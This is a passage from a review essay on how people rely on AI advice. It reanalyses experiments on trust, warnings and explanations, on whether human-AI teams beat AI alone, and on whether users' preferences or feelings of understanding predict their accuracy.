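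Inkpen and colleagues also varied the type of mistake the AI made while keeping its accuracy at 75%. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels (75% correct) than stalled ones (57%). One version of the AI caught 95% of the stalled vessels but often mistook flowing ones for stalled. With this version, middle performers went from 70% to 80%, and six of the eight did better than the AI. With the other two versions, middle performers reached 70% and 72%. An AI that makes different mistakes from the person increases both *p* and *q*, so a selective person has more to gain. This version's mistakes were also easier to catch, because players were good at seeing when blood was flowing.

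The players' ratings of the AI did not reflect this advantage. On average, they rated the three versions between 3.29 and 3.35 out of 5, and the version that most helped the middle performers was rated slightly lower than the others. This is only a small test of whether ratings predict which design helps most, because few people used each version, and accuracy across all players did not differ significantly between versions. The players had also not worked out where the AI went wrong. Of the 16 who answered the question about the version that raised false alarms, only five said that it made more errors on flowing vessels. That version was right 92% of the time when it said "flowing" and 68% of the time when it said "stalled", which is about as often as a middle performer. A player could reasonably trust its "flowing" answers much more than its "stalled" answers, but could not express that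 difference in a single rating of the AI.

### When the advice is poor

In a Lancaster University study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 online participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Half the participants saw guidance that supposedly came from an AI, and the other half saw guidance that supposedly came from people. In both cases, the guidance was right half of the time. A group in an earlier study had scored 67% on such faces without guidance, so the simple formula predicts that following the guidance should lower people's accuracy.

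On average they lost almost no accuracy, scoring 66% with the AI's guidance and 67% with the human guidance. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right suggestions and only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Much of that difference would have appeared even if nobody had read the guidance. A person who is right on 67% of the faces will agree by coincidence with about 27 of the right suggestions and 13 of the wrong ones. Against this baseline, the guidance corrected roughly 27% of the errors people would otherwise have made and turned roughly 15% of their right answers into wrong ones. Participants were therefore somewhat selective, but less than the raw counts imply. Because people would have been right more often than wrong, the two percentages amount to about the same number of answers, so the gains and losses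 cancelled out.

In this task, people who said they used the guidance less were more accurate. Those who said they always used it were right on 62% of the faces, compared with 67% for those who said they sometimes used it and 70% for those who said they did not. Even those who said they always used it agreed with it on only 50 of the 80 faces.

After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about AI. Some statements were critical, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and people who disagreed with these more strongly did worse on the task. Among those who had received AI guidance, accuracy was roughly three percentage points lower for each additional point of disagreement on the five-point scale. Answers to the positive statements, such as the claim that AI can help people feel happier, did not predict accuracy. The study therefore links worse decisions more to a lack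 of wariness than to enthusiasm. The questionnaire measured attitudes to AI in general, not trust in the AI that gave the guidance.

The link was not significant among participants with human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ.

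The results give little support for explaining the finding by saying that less wary people followed the AI more. The paper interprets its measure of response bias as a tendency to answer "real", but the measure is based on how often people were right when the guidance was right and how often they were wrong when it was wrong. It therefore measures how readily people followed the guidance, and attitudes to AI did not predict it. The less wary participants may have been less selective about when to follow the guidance, or they may have been worse at judging faces.

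### When trust rises and falls

Trust also changes from one decision to the next. *Adjust for Trust* tracked it over 30 consecutive decisions. Thirty people answered school science questions with a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and another 30 used an overconfident one. Twenty doctors diagnosed written cases with an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy. Each time, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

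The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in the overconfident version. People alone were right on 67% of the science questions, and the doctors on 74% of the cases. By the simple formula, following the AI more should slightly help people answering science questions with the well-matched version, and slightly hurt the doctors and those answering science questions with the overconfident version. Following the AI selectively could raise accuracy much more. If people's errors on the science questions were independent of the AI's, someone who switched to the well-matched AI's answer exactly when it was right would score about 90%.

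When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses that conflicted with their own first answer, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that conflicted with theirs, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from .80 to .95. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the .25 in the student task, because the paper pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the last trust rating, and correlated the rating with the average rate of switching at each rating. Averaging removes most of the chance variation that weakens correlations between individuals.

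The paper concludes that both very low and very high trust lead to worse decisions, but the pattern of errors alone cannot establish this. Anyone who becomes more willing to accept advice will reject correct advice less often and accept wrong advice more often, even if the AI is so accurate that they should accept all of its advice. To support its conclusion, the paper needed evidence that people could have made better decisions when their trust was very low or very high.

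In the paper's later experiments, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer when a person's trust fell below 5. This improved accuracy by between 10% and 19% on decisions where the AI disagreed with a person of low trust. When trust rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and accuracy improved by between 8% and 20% on the corresponding decisions. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance at high trust. Showing explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse. So people at both extremes were making avoidable mistakes, although only 20 or 30 people took part in each condition. Attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour did not reliably identify when it was low or high, so asking people gave information for this purpose that their behaviour did not.

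### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether a warning would keep people from accepting too much wrong advice. Some of the 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and the others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everyone did their task alone and then, on another day, with simulated AI advice. The advice was right 90% of the time in the first and last thirds of the task, but its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% in the middle third. Its overall accuracy was 80%.

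Half the participants read that the AI was generally good and that they should use it. The other half read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that human intuition was useful for spotting less obvious ones, and that they should be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with *d*′, a score from signal detection theory on which 0 means a person cannot tell two categories apart. With the AI, scores rose by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the group told to use it.

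According to the abstract, the instruction made performance worse, but the discussion more cautiously describes no change with a small tendency to worsen. The discussion fits the evidence better, since the estimates for the two groups overlap and the results differed across the four versions of the experiment, in one of which the instruction appeared to help. The clearest difference was that the sceptical group gained a little less from right advice. They may also have lost a little less from wrong advice, but that difference was too small to be sure of. The instruction seems to have made people slightly less willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. When the advice is right 80% of the time, that reluctance can lower accuracy more than it can raise it.

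The instruction also failed to change average stated trust by any clear amount. The experiment is therefore a good test of a warning but a poor test of lower trust. Comparing individuals, *Interacting with fallible AI* found that people with more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, much as in the face-matching study. Trust fell slightly after the run of bad advice, yet performance returned to its earlier level once the advice was good again. (The abstract describes trust as rising, but the results and discussion both describe a fall.)

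Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, and note that it stayed on the screen throughout. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI was wrong about one mixture. In the first phase, people who had been warned about errors misclassified this mixture 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had not been warned and 4% for people without the AI. In the second phase, the rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. The warning therefore made little difference when people first used the AI, but may have helped them afterwards.

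### Beating the better of the two

A team is worth having if it decides more accurately than whichever of the person and the AI is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, with 370 separate comparisons, to see how often this happens. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average difference as −0.23, a fairly small effect on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation. (It also describes the teams as worse than "either working alone", which is a mistake. A team can fall short of the AI and still do much better than the person would have done.)

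The average covers different kinds of work. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, reports in a press release (2024) that teams of people and AI often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. It also reports that teams were more likely to succeed when people working alone outperformed the AI.

Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, sums up the last point as "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". On this view, people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at spotting its errors, as the low performers in the blood-vessel task were. But the same result would appear if everyone were equally good at spotting errors and simply reluctant to change their minds, because reluctance makes people reject more correct answers when the AI is more accurate. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in half of the cases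 where only the AI is right and in a fifth of those where only they are right. If the person's accuracy is 65% and the AI's is 75%, and their errors are independent, the team reaches 74.9%, just below the AI alone. If the person's accuracy is 75% and the AI's is 65%, the team reaches 77.9%, above the person alone.

If reluctance is the problem, more trust would raise the first of these teams above the AI's accuracy, as long as people stayed equally selective. If people judge advice poorly, more trust would bring them closer to the AI's accuracy but not, by itself, past it. The face-matching experiments show signs of both problems, since Carragher and colleagues' participants overruled right decisions by the AI and also accepted wrong ones.

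Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their average is weak evidence about teams that use the more capable AI systems of 2026. Later experiments by Kokje and colleagues gave a similar result with a face-matching model that was right about 93% of the time. The average team did not beat the model, although some individuals did. As an AI becomes more accurate, people have fewer errors to correct and lose more accuracy by overruling it. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person is right 82% of the time, and their errors are independent, only the person is right in about 4 cases in 100, and only the AI is right in about 17. Even if the person corrected the AI in all 4, they would have to accept its answer in more than three-quarters of the 17 to do better than the AI alone.

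## Whether people decide better with the aid they prefer

People usually perform somewhat better with the software they prefer, but there are many exceptions. Preference may predict performance less well when the software gives advice. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes with one of the two kinds of explanation, and most people preferred that kind. Their accuracy over all the plates was about the same with both.

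### Preference and performance with ordinary software

Usability researchers debated this question long before AI advice was common. Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, reviewed 57 published studies to see whether users preferred the interface with which they performed best. Preference and performance favoured the same interface in about three-quarters of cases, according to the summary by Hornbæk and Law (2007) in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. Choosing between two interfaces by users' preferences therefore picks the worse one about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

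Nielsen and Levy could record only which interface came out ahead, because the original papers did not report enough statistical detail. Hornbæk and Law therefore requested the raw data for 386 studies from 2003 to 2005, and obtained usable data for 73. More than half of these studies were about pointing devices, navigation or search. Thirty-nine of the 73 measured both satisfaction and effectiveness, meaning how accurately and completely people did the task. The correlation between the two averaged .164 (95% confidence interval about .10 to .23) and was positive in 86% of the studies. The average was higher, at .243, in studies that compared error rates with the interface people said they preferred.

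Even a correlation of .243 can matter in practice. In those studies, people made over a quarter fewer errors with the interface they preferred (an error rate of about 13%, versus 18% with the other) and were about 20% faster.

The two reviews disagree less than they appear to. If preference and performance both followed bell curves, Nielsen and Levy's agreement in three-quarters of two-way comparisons would correspond to a correlation of about .7, whereas Hornbæk and Law's correlation of .243 would mean agreement in only about 58%. But Nielsen and Levy compared designs using each study's overall results, which largely average out differences between individuals, while Hornbæk and Law used each person's own results. Less skilled people make more errors with any interface, which weakens the correlation even if everyone prefers the interface that suits them better. Nielsen and Levy's figure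 is therefore closer to what a buyer needs to know, if published studies are typical.

The timing and wording of the question also matter. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) drew on 90 usability tests. The usual measures of usability had correlations between .44 and .60 when researchers took every measure task by task, but between .16 and .24 when users rated their satisfaction only once, for the whole test. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (2000) warns that ratings given after a trial may record a lasting impression of a system without predicting performance well. A satisfaction score also cannot simply replace a preference, since the two had an average correlation of .49 in ten of Hornbæk and Law's studies that collected both.

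### When users like the worse design

The exceptions were common enough for Andre and Wickens to write a 1995 article about them, *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. *Preference-Performance Dissociation in Golf Putting* describes two studies in which computer professionals' preferences did not match their performance, though such people might be expected to judge interfaces well. One study was on interfaces for choosing groceries, and the other was on the buttons and menus that control a program.

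Smallman and St. John, in *Naive Realism*, repeatedly found the same mismatch in studies of tactical displays for the US Navy. Users strongly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John attribute the demand for realism partly to users' and designers' beliefs about how vision works. Novelty can have a similar effect. *Challenges and Paradoxes of Human Factors in Health Technology Design* suggests that users may prefer a medical device because they enjoy its appearance or unusual controls.

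Bailey (1993) concluded that designers should treat preference and performance as separate goals and choose one, because they rarely have time to optimise both. On this view, only a performance test can show whether performance is acceptable. That advice seems too strong for software in general if users prefer the better-performing interface three times out of four. But it may suit AI advice better, because users are less likely to notice their mistakes as they happen. Clicking the wrong button in an ordinary interface means going back and clicking again, which is slow and annoying, whereas someone who accepts a wrong recommendation finishes the case quickly, with no sign that anything went wrong.

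Hornbæk and Law's data give this idea some indirect support. They separated mistakes people make during a task, such as missed clicks, from mistakes in the finished result. Making fewer mistakes during the task correlated with efficiency at .441, compared with .155 for making fewer mistakes in the result. If users judge an interface partly by how quickly the work goes, their preference will reflect mistakes during the task more than mistakes in the result, which are the kind that following wrong advice produces.

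### The food experiment

One of the two simulated AIs in the food experiment listed the main ingredients on the plate, as if applying a rule about which foods are fatty. The other showed photographs of four plates that it presented as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call the first kind of explanation deductive and the second inductive, but "ingredient lists" and "example plates" are easier to remember.

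Everyone who received explanations saw 12 plates with ingredient lists and 12 with example plates, and about half started with the ingredient lists. Each AI erred on three of its 12 plates. For example, the AI that listed ingredients mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and the AI that showed example plates mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

The researchers ran two online experiments with these explanations, using different participants in each. In the first, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real decision. They saw the plate, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide, a common test of understanding. In the second, 102 people made the real decision about each plate. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no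 AI.

| | Proxy task: ingredient lists | Proxy task: example plates | Real decision: ingredient lists | Real decision: example plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share who preferred it | 38% | 62% | 63% | 37% |
| Correct overall | 64% | 64% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI erred | 41% | 40% | 48% | 63% |

(The overall figures for the real decision are calculated from the paper's results for right and wrong advice.)

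When people made the real decision, they trusted the ingredient lists more than the example plates and preferred them. They also tended to call the lists more helpful, and 68% chose the AI that gave ingredient lists when asked which AI had helped more. Yet they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers with ingredient lists and 37% with example plates. When the AI was right, they answered correctly about equally often, 81% of the time with ingredient lists and 78% with example plates.

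With the ingredient lists, the design they preferred, people agreed with the AI more often but were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 29 percentage points with the lists and by 41 with the example photographs. This may be because it is easier to see that a photograph of fries does not match a plate of churros than to check a list of ingredients against a picture.

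The 15-point gap is large but comes from few decisions. Each person saw only three AI errors with each kind of explanation, so the gap amounts to a little under half a plate per person. Chance is still unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison was statistically significant (p = .01), the researchers varied which foods the AI got wrong, and they report finding the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up, though they give no figures for the repeats.

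### Where ratings and accuracy agreed

The paper's abstract states that subjective measures did not predict performance in the real task. That is true when comparing the two kinds of explanation, but not when comparing explanations with the AI's answer alone. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answer (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26). They were also more accurate (74% against 68%), so using trust ratings to decide whether to add explanations would have led to the right choice.

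This second comparison is less certain than a p-value of .02 would normally indicate, because the test treated all 2,016 decisions as independent even though each of the 84 people made 24 of them. Only 19 of the people worked without explanations. Even so, the higher-rated design was more accurate in one of the experiment's comparisons and let more errors through in the other. Two cases are too few to estimate how often ratings are misleading.

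Even with explanations, people using the AI were no more accurate than the AI alone. Without the AI, people were right on 46% of the plates, slightly worse than guessing, so they had a lot to gain from its advice. With the AI and its explanations, they scored a point less than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers.

### When the preferred design would win

Although people missed more errors with the ingredient lists, they may have accepted slightly more right answers with them. Which design gives the more accurate team then depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is again the AI's accuracy, the paper's figures give

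accuracy with ingredient lists = 0.81*a* + 0.48(1 − *a*)

accuracy with example plates = 0.78*a* + 0.63(1 − *a*).

People would decide equally well with either aid when 0.03*a* = 0.15(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, which gives *a* = 0.15 / 0.18, or about 83%. Most people preferred the ingredient lists, but they would decide better with them than with the example plates only if the AI were more accurate than that.

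| Accuracy of the AI | Team with ingredient lists | Team with example plates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| 75% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| 83% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 77.7% | 76.5% |

The calculation is only an illustration, because the difference between 81% and 78% was not statistically significant. Calculated from the reported test, the plausible range for the true difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the example plates to about 9 points in favour of the ingredient lists. If the difference were 9 points, the break-even would fall to about 63%, and the preferred design would already have been better in the experiment. If it were 1 point, the break-even would rise to 94%. If it were zero or favoured the example plates, the ingredient lists would not be better at any accuracy below 100%.

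The formula also counts every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even would be about 94% instead of 83%. This weighting might suit a screening tool for a dangerous disease if the AI's errors are mostly missed cases.

It also assumes that people would treat a better AI exactly as they treated this one. In practice, they tend to rely more on automation when it is more accurate. If they did not, both teams would be at least 12 points less accurate than a 90% accurate AI working alone, because people would still reject about a fifth of its right answers. The team with the ingredient lists would be more accurate than the other team, but it would be best to let the AI decide.

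Still, the break-even shows why a preference for one design cannot be right or wrong in general. If a software update had raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 90%, the design people in the experiment preferred could have gone from slightly worse to slightly better, even with their preference and habits unchanged.

### Did the people who preferred a design do better with it?

The paper reports how many people preferred each design and their average accuracy, but not whether each person was more accurate with the design they preferred. About 41 of the 65 people preferred the ingredient lists and 24 preferred the example plates. The 15-point average gap on the AI's errors could have come from very different individual results.

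Two extreme patterns would produce the same averages, and the truth probably lies somewhere between them. In the first, the 41 caught errors equally well with both designs, and the 24 did about 41 points better with the example plates. Nobody would then have been worse off with the design they preferred, and letting everyone choose would have been sensible. In the second, the 24 did equally well with both designs, and the 41 did about 24 points worse with the ingredient lists. Most people would then have chosen the design that made their decisions worse.

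The distinction matters for software that lets each user pick how the AI explains itself. The design that users prefer on average can be the wrong one to impose on everybody, even if most individuals know what suits them. Some evidence suggests that individual preferences can be informative. In the face-matching study by Carragher and colleagues, people who preferred the system's help to another person's improved more when they used it. But that preference was about whether to have the system's help at all, and people may be less well informed when they choose between two ways of explaining the same kind of advice.

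To test whether a person decides better with the design they prefer, researchers would need to show each person many more AI errors. With only three errors per design, someone who is equally good with both will often catch one more error with one of them by luck.

### How the task changes the preference

The preference was reversed in the proxy task, where most people trusted the AI with example plates more and 62% preferred it. Both results were significant, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues attribute it to mental effort, because people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer but not to make their own decision.

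A developer who tested the two designs with the proxy task would therefore have been wrong about which one users of the finished product would like. By coincidence, the developer would also have chosen the design with which people caught more errors. Performance on the proxy task would not have helped the developer choose, since people guessed the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with both designs.

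That score is surprisingly low. Participants knew the true fat content of each plate and the AI was right on 75% of them, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%. The explanations may have misled people, or people may have hurried, since the study took seven minutes on average. Either way, the identical scores are weak evidence that people understood the two AIs equally well.

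The two experiments differed in more than the task. The proxy task gave people the true fat content, and its explanations left out the AI's answer. The experiments also had different participants, and those who made the real decisions earned $5 instead of $2. Buçinca and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the task better by randomly assigning people to one task or the other in a single experiment. Still, the result shows that a preference between two explanations need not carry over from one use to another.

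### Thinking aloud

To find out why people preferred one explanation to the other, Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the real decisions in person while thinking aloud. Designers often use this method to learn how people experience a product.

In the interviews, eight of the 11 participants preferred the example plates, compared with 37% of participants in the online experiment. Nine said they trusted the examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. If the true share preferring the examples were 37%, eight or more of 11 people would prefer them only about 2% of the time by chance. One participant took the photographs as evidence and said, "I knew that it had data backing it up." Another reasoned that an AI able to recognise a steak probably knew more about its fat content than they did.

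Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking aloud made people think harder about the explanations. It may have worked as a form of cognitive forcing and brought their preferences closer to those in the proxy task. But the participants also differed from the online workers in education and age, and they had a researcher in the room, so speaking aloud may not be the cause.

The interviews and the online experiment also produced different results on errors. Online, people accepted more errors with the ingredient lists. In the interviews, the paper reports that participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often with the example plates, although many said these made mistakes easier to spot. Some failed to notice that the food in the main photograph was different, and others thought it similar enough. The interviews included too few people, and the paper describes them too briefly, to overturn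 the online result. In both settings, though, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation that most of them preferred.

This could happen if people prefer advice that they find convincing. A convincing explanation makes both right and wrong answers easier to accept. People who never learn which answers were wrong would notice only that the advice seemed to make sense. Two designs and 76 people are far too few to establish this as a rule.

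### Preferring to work by hand

People can also prefer not to use an AI that improves their work. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, studied 78 professionals who draw a box around every face in a video, adjusting it from frame to frame, so that software can blur the faces. Recall, the share of real faces that end up with a box, matters most because one missed face in a single frame can reveal who someone is.

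Xu and colleagues divided the annotators into three groups of 26. One group worked by hand, with the simple tool they already knew. The other two corrected boxes drawn by a working face-detection system, which had two versions. The "restrained" version marked only faces it detected with high confidence. The "zealous" version also marked doubtful ones, so it missed fewer faces but drew more boxes that the annotators had to delete. Each annotator worked through 24 half-minute videos over two or three weeks, then 12 more without any AI.

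In the first part, both groups with an AI had higher recall than the group without one. The table gives the time they took and their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of boxes that were correct.

| | F1 score of the AI alone | F1 score of the final boxes | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| With the restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| With the zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

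Both human-AI teams did better than the AI alone and people alone, which such teams rarely do in decision experiments. The annotators with the zealous AI were the fastest and had higher recall than those with the restrained AI.

After the first part, both groups with an AI said it made the work easier than doing it by hand. After the second part, in which they went back to working by hand, they preferred the manual method in several respects. The AI had not changed between the two answers, so at least one of them is a poor measure of how well it worked.

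Xu and colleagues suggest that people may favour whichever method they used last. Their experiment can't rule this out, because everyone who tried both methods used the AI first. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order. The annotators in Xu's study, who had between two months and five years of experience, may also have favoured the manual tool because they knew it from earlier projects.

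The annotators may also have known which method found more faces but judged the methods by something other than accuracy. They earned their normal hourly wage however quickly they worked, so their employer benefited from the time saved. After they lost the AI, more of their videos had low recall, which Xu and colleagues interpret as some people returning to a standard they were comfortable with. Someone who thought that standard was good enough could reasonably be annoyed by an AI that marks every doubtful face, because it makes those faces harder to overlook.

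Usability ratings also did not show which tool was most effective. At the end of the first part, all three groups completed the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire on how easy a product is to use. Their scores did not differ significantly, although the group with the zealous AI had got better results than the group working by hand and had finished each video in 30% less time. With 26 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. It was large enough to detect the differences in speed and recall, partly because each person annotated 24 videos but rated the tool only once.

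## Feeling that one understands an explanation

People may feel that they understand an AI, be able to predict its answers, or be able to notice when it is wrong, and they can have any one of these without the other two. In the food experiment, for example, people rated their understanding of the two kinds of explanation about equally but caught more errors with one of them.

Even someone who can predict an AI's answers perfectly may not know which ones are wrong. Suppose a food AI mistakes green apples for avocados. A person who has learned this can predict that it will call a plate of sliced green apples fatty. To reject that answer, they also need to know that apples contain almost no fat.

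### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they wrote explanations of how four of these work, showing how each step causes the next. They also answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the objects than before.

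Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). The modesty that any test might produce therefore doesn't fully explain the drop in their self-ratings.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Learners also seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. The essay *Illusions of Understanding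 in the Sciences* argues that people may also mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and a shallow explanation for a deep one if they regard its source as an authority.

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who use AI explanations. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen "understandable" explanations felt that they understood the model's behaviour but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

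People's ratings of their own understanding can still predict how well they understand, even if they overestimate it. If everyone rated their understanding two points too high, the people who gave a 6 would still understand more than those who gave a 5, and researchers could still use the ratings to compare people or designs. To find out whether the ratings are predictive, researchers have to compare them with test scores.

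### Predicting the AI's next answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made this comparison with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students tried to predict the answers of two kinds of model. One labeled lines from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were usually right 80% to 84% of the time, but Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the models were right only half the time, so that students couldn't score well by giving the correct answer instead of working out what the model would do.

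In one version of the test, students studied 16 cases with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted its answers to the new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case, the model's answer and a slightly altered copy of the case. They predicted the model's answer to the altered copy, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

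Each student received one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, an established method, lists the words or facts that most influenced the answer, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same answer very likely.
- The prototype method shows the known example that the model treats as most similar.
- The decision-boundary method shows small changes that would reverse the answer.
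- The composite explanation combines the other four.

Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Without explanations, they predicted the model's answer correctly 63% of the time for film reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Average rating, reviews | Gain, reviews | Average rating, incomes | Gain, incomes |
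|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, and the gains have margins of error of about 9 to 13 points. When Hase and Bansal analyzed the two versions of the test separately instead, prototypes improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points. These are the only two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

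Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who had just rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the altered case correctly, and found no evidence that they were. They estimate that a rating of 5 rather than 4 goes with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes. As they acknowledge, this does not rule out a link. At the top of those ranges, accuracy would differ by roughly 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would make the ratings quite useful.

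Their analysis also compares single responses, so it does not test whether a method's average rating predicts how much students gain from it. As a rough check, the table's averages for the five methods give a correlation between rating and gain of about .50 for reviews and .54 for incomes. These look much more favorable to ratings than the paper's conclusion, but with five methods a correlation has to reach about .88 to be significant. Students also gave the composite explanation of incomes the second-highest rating and gained almost nothing from it. The experiment is stronger evidence that most explanations taught students little about the model than that ratings can't identify the useful ones.

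One of the film reviews shows that an explanation can make one answer clear without helping students predict the next. The model judged the line "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The Anchor explanation gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this answer. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the model's answer became negative. A student who thought they knew why the model judged the first line positive had learned nothing about how it would judge the line without that word. Across all types of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

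Other researchers have had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. Treviso and Martins found some explanations useful, but their participants predicted the answer from the explanation alone. An explanation can seem useful in that kind of test because it reveals the answer, which is why Hase and Bansal never tested students on cases whose explanations they had seen.

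### Predicting the AI and catching its mistakes

Simple models whose workings people can see should be the easiest to understand, and perhaps to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants in the United States. People estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predicted price. Every group got the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

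In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the simple formula guessed the model's prediction most accurately, so by this test they understood it best, but they were no better at using it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the simple visible model about as closely as others followed the complex hidden one, and everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. They reported slightly more confidence in their model's predictions (by 0.25 on a five-point scale), but this difference did not recur in the second experiment, which repeated the first with lower prices.

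The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Seeing exactly why the price is so high may make it seem justified, but people still have to notice that few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

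Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two other causes. People who understood the formula had correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. The numbers in the formula may also have distracted them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

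The fourth experiment removed the step where people guessed the model's prediction. As before, those who saw the formula corrected the price less, so the guess on the screen can't fully explain this. Other participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them, seeing the formula made no significant difference. This supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout, although a smaller difference may have remained for the more extreme of the two unusual apartments (p = .10).

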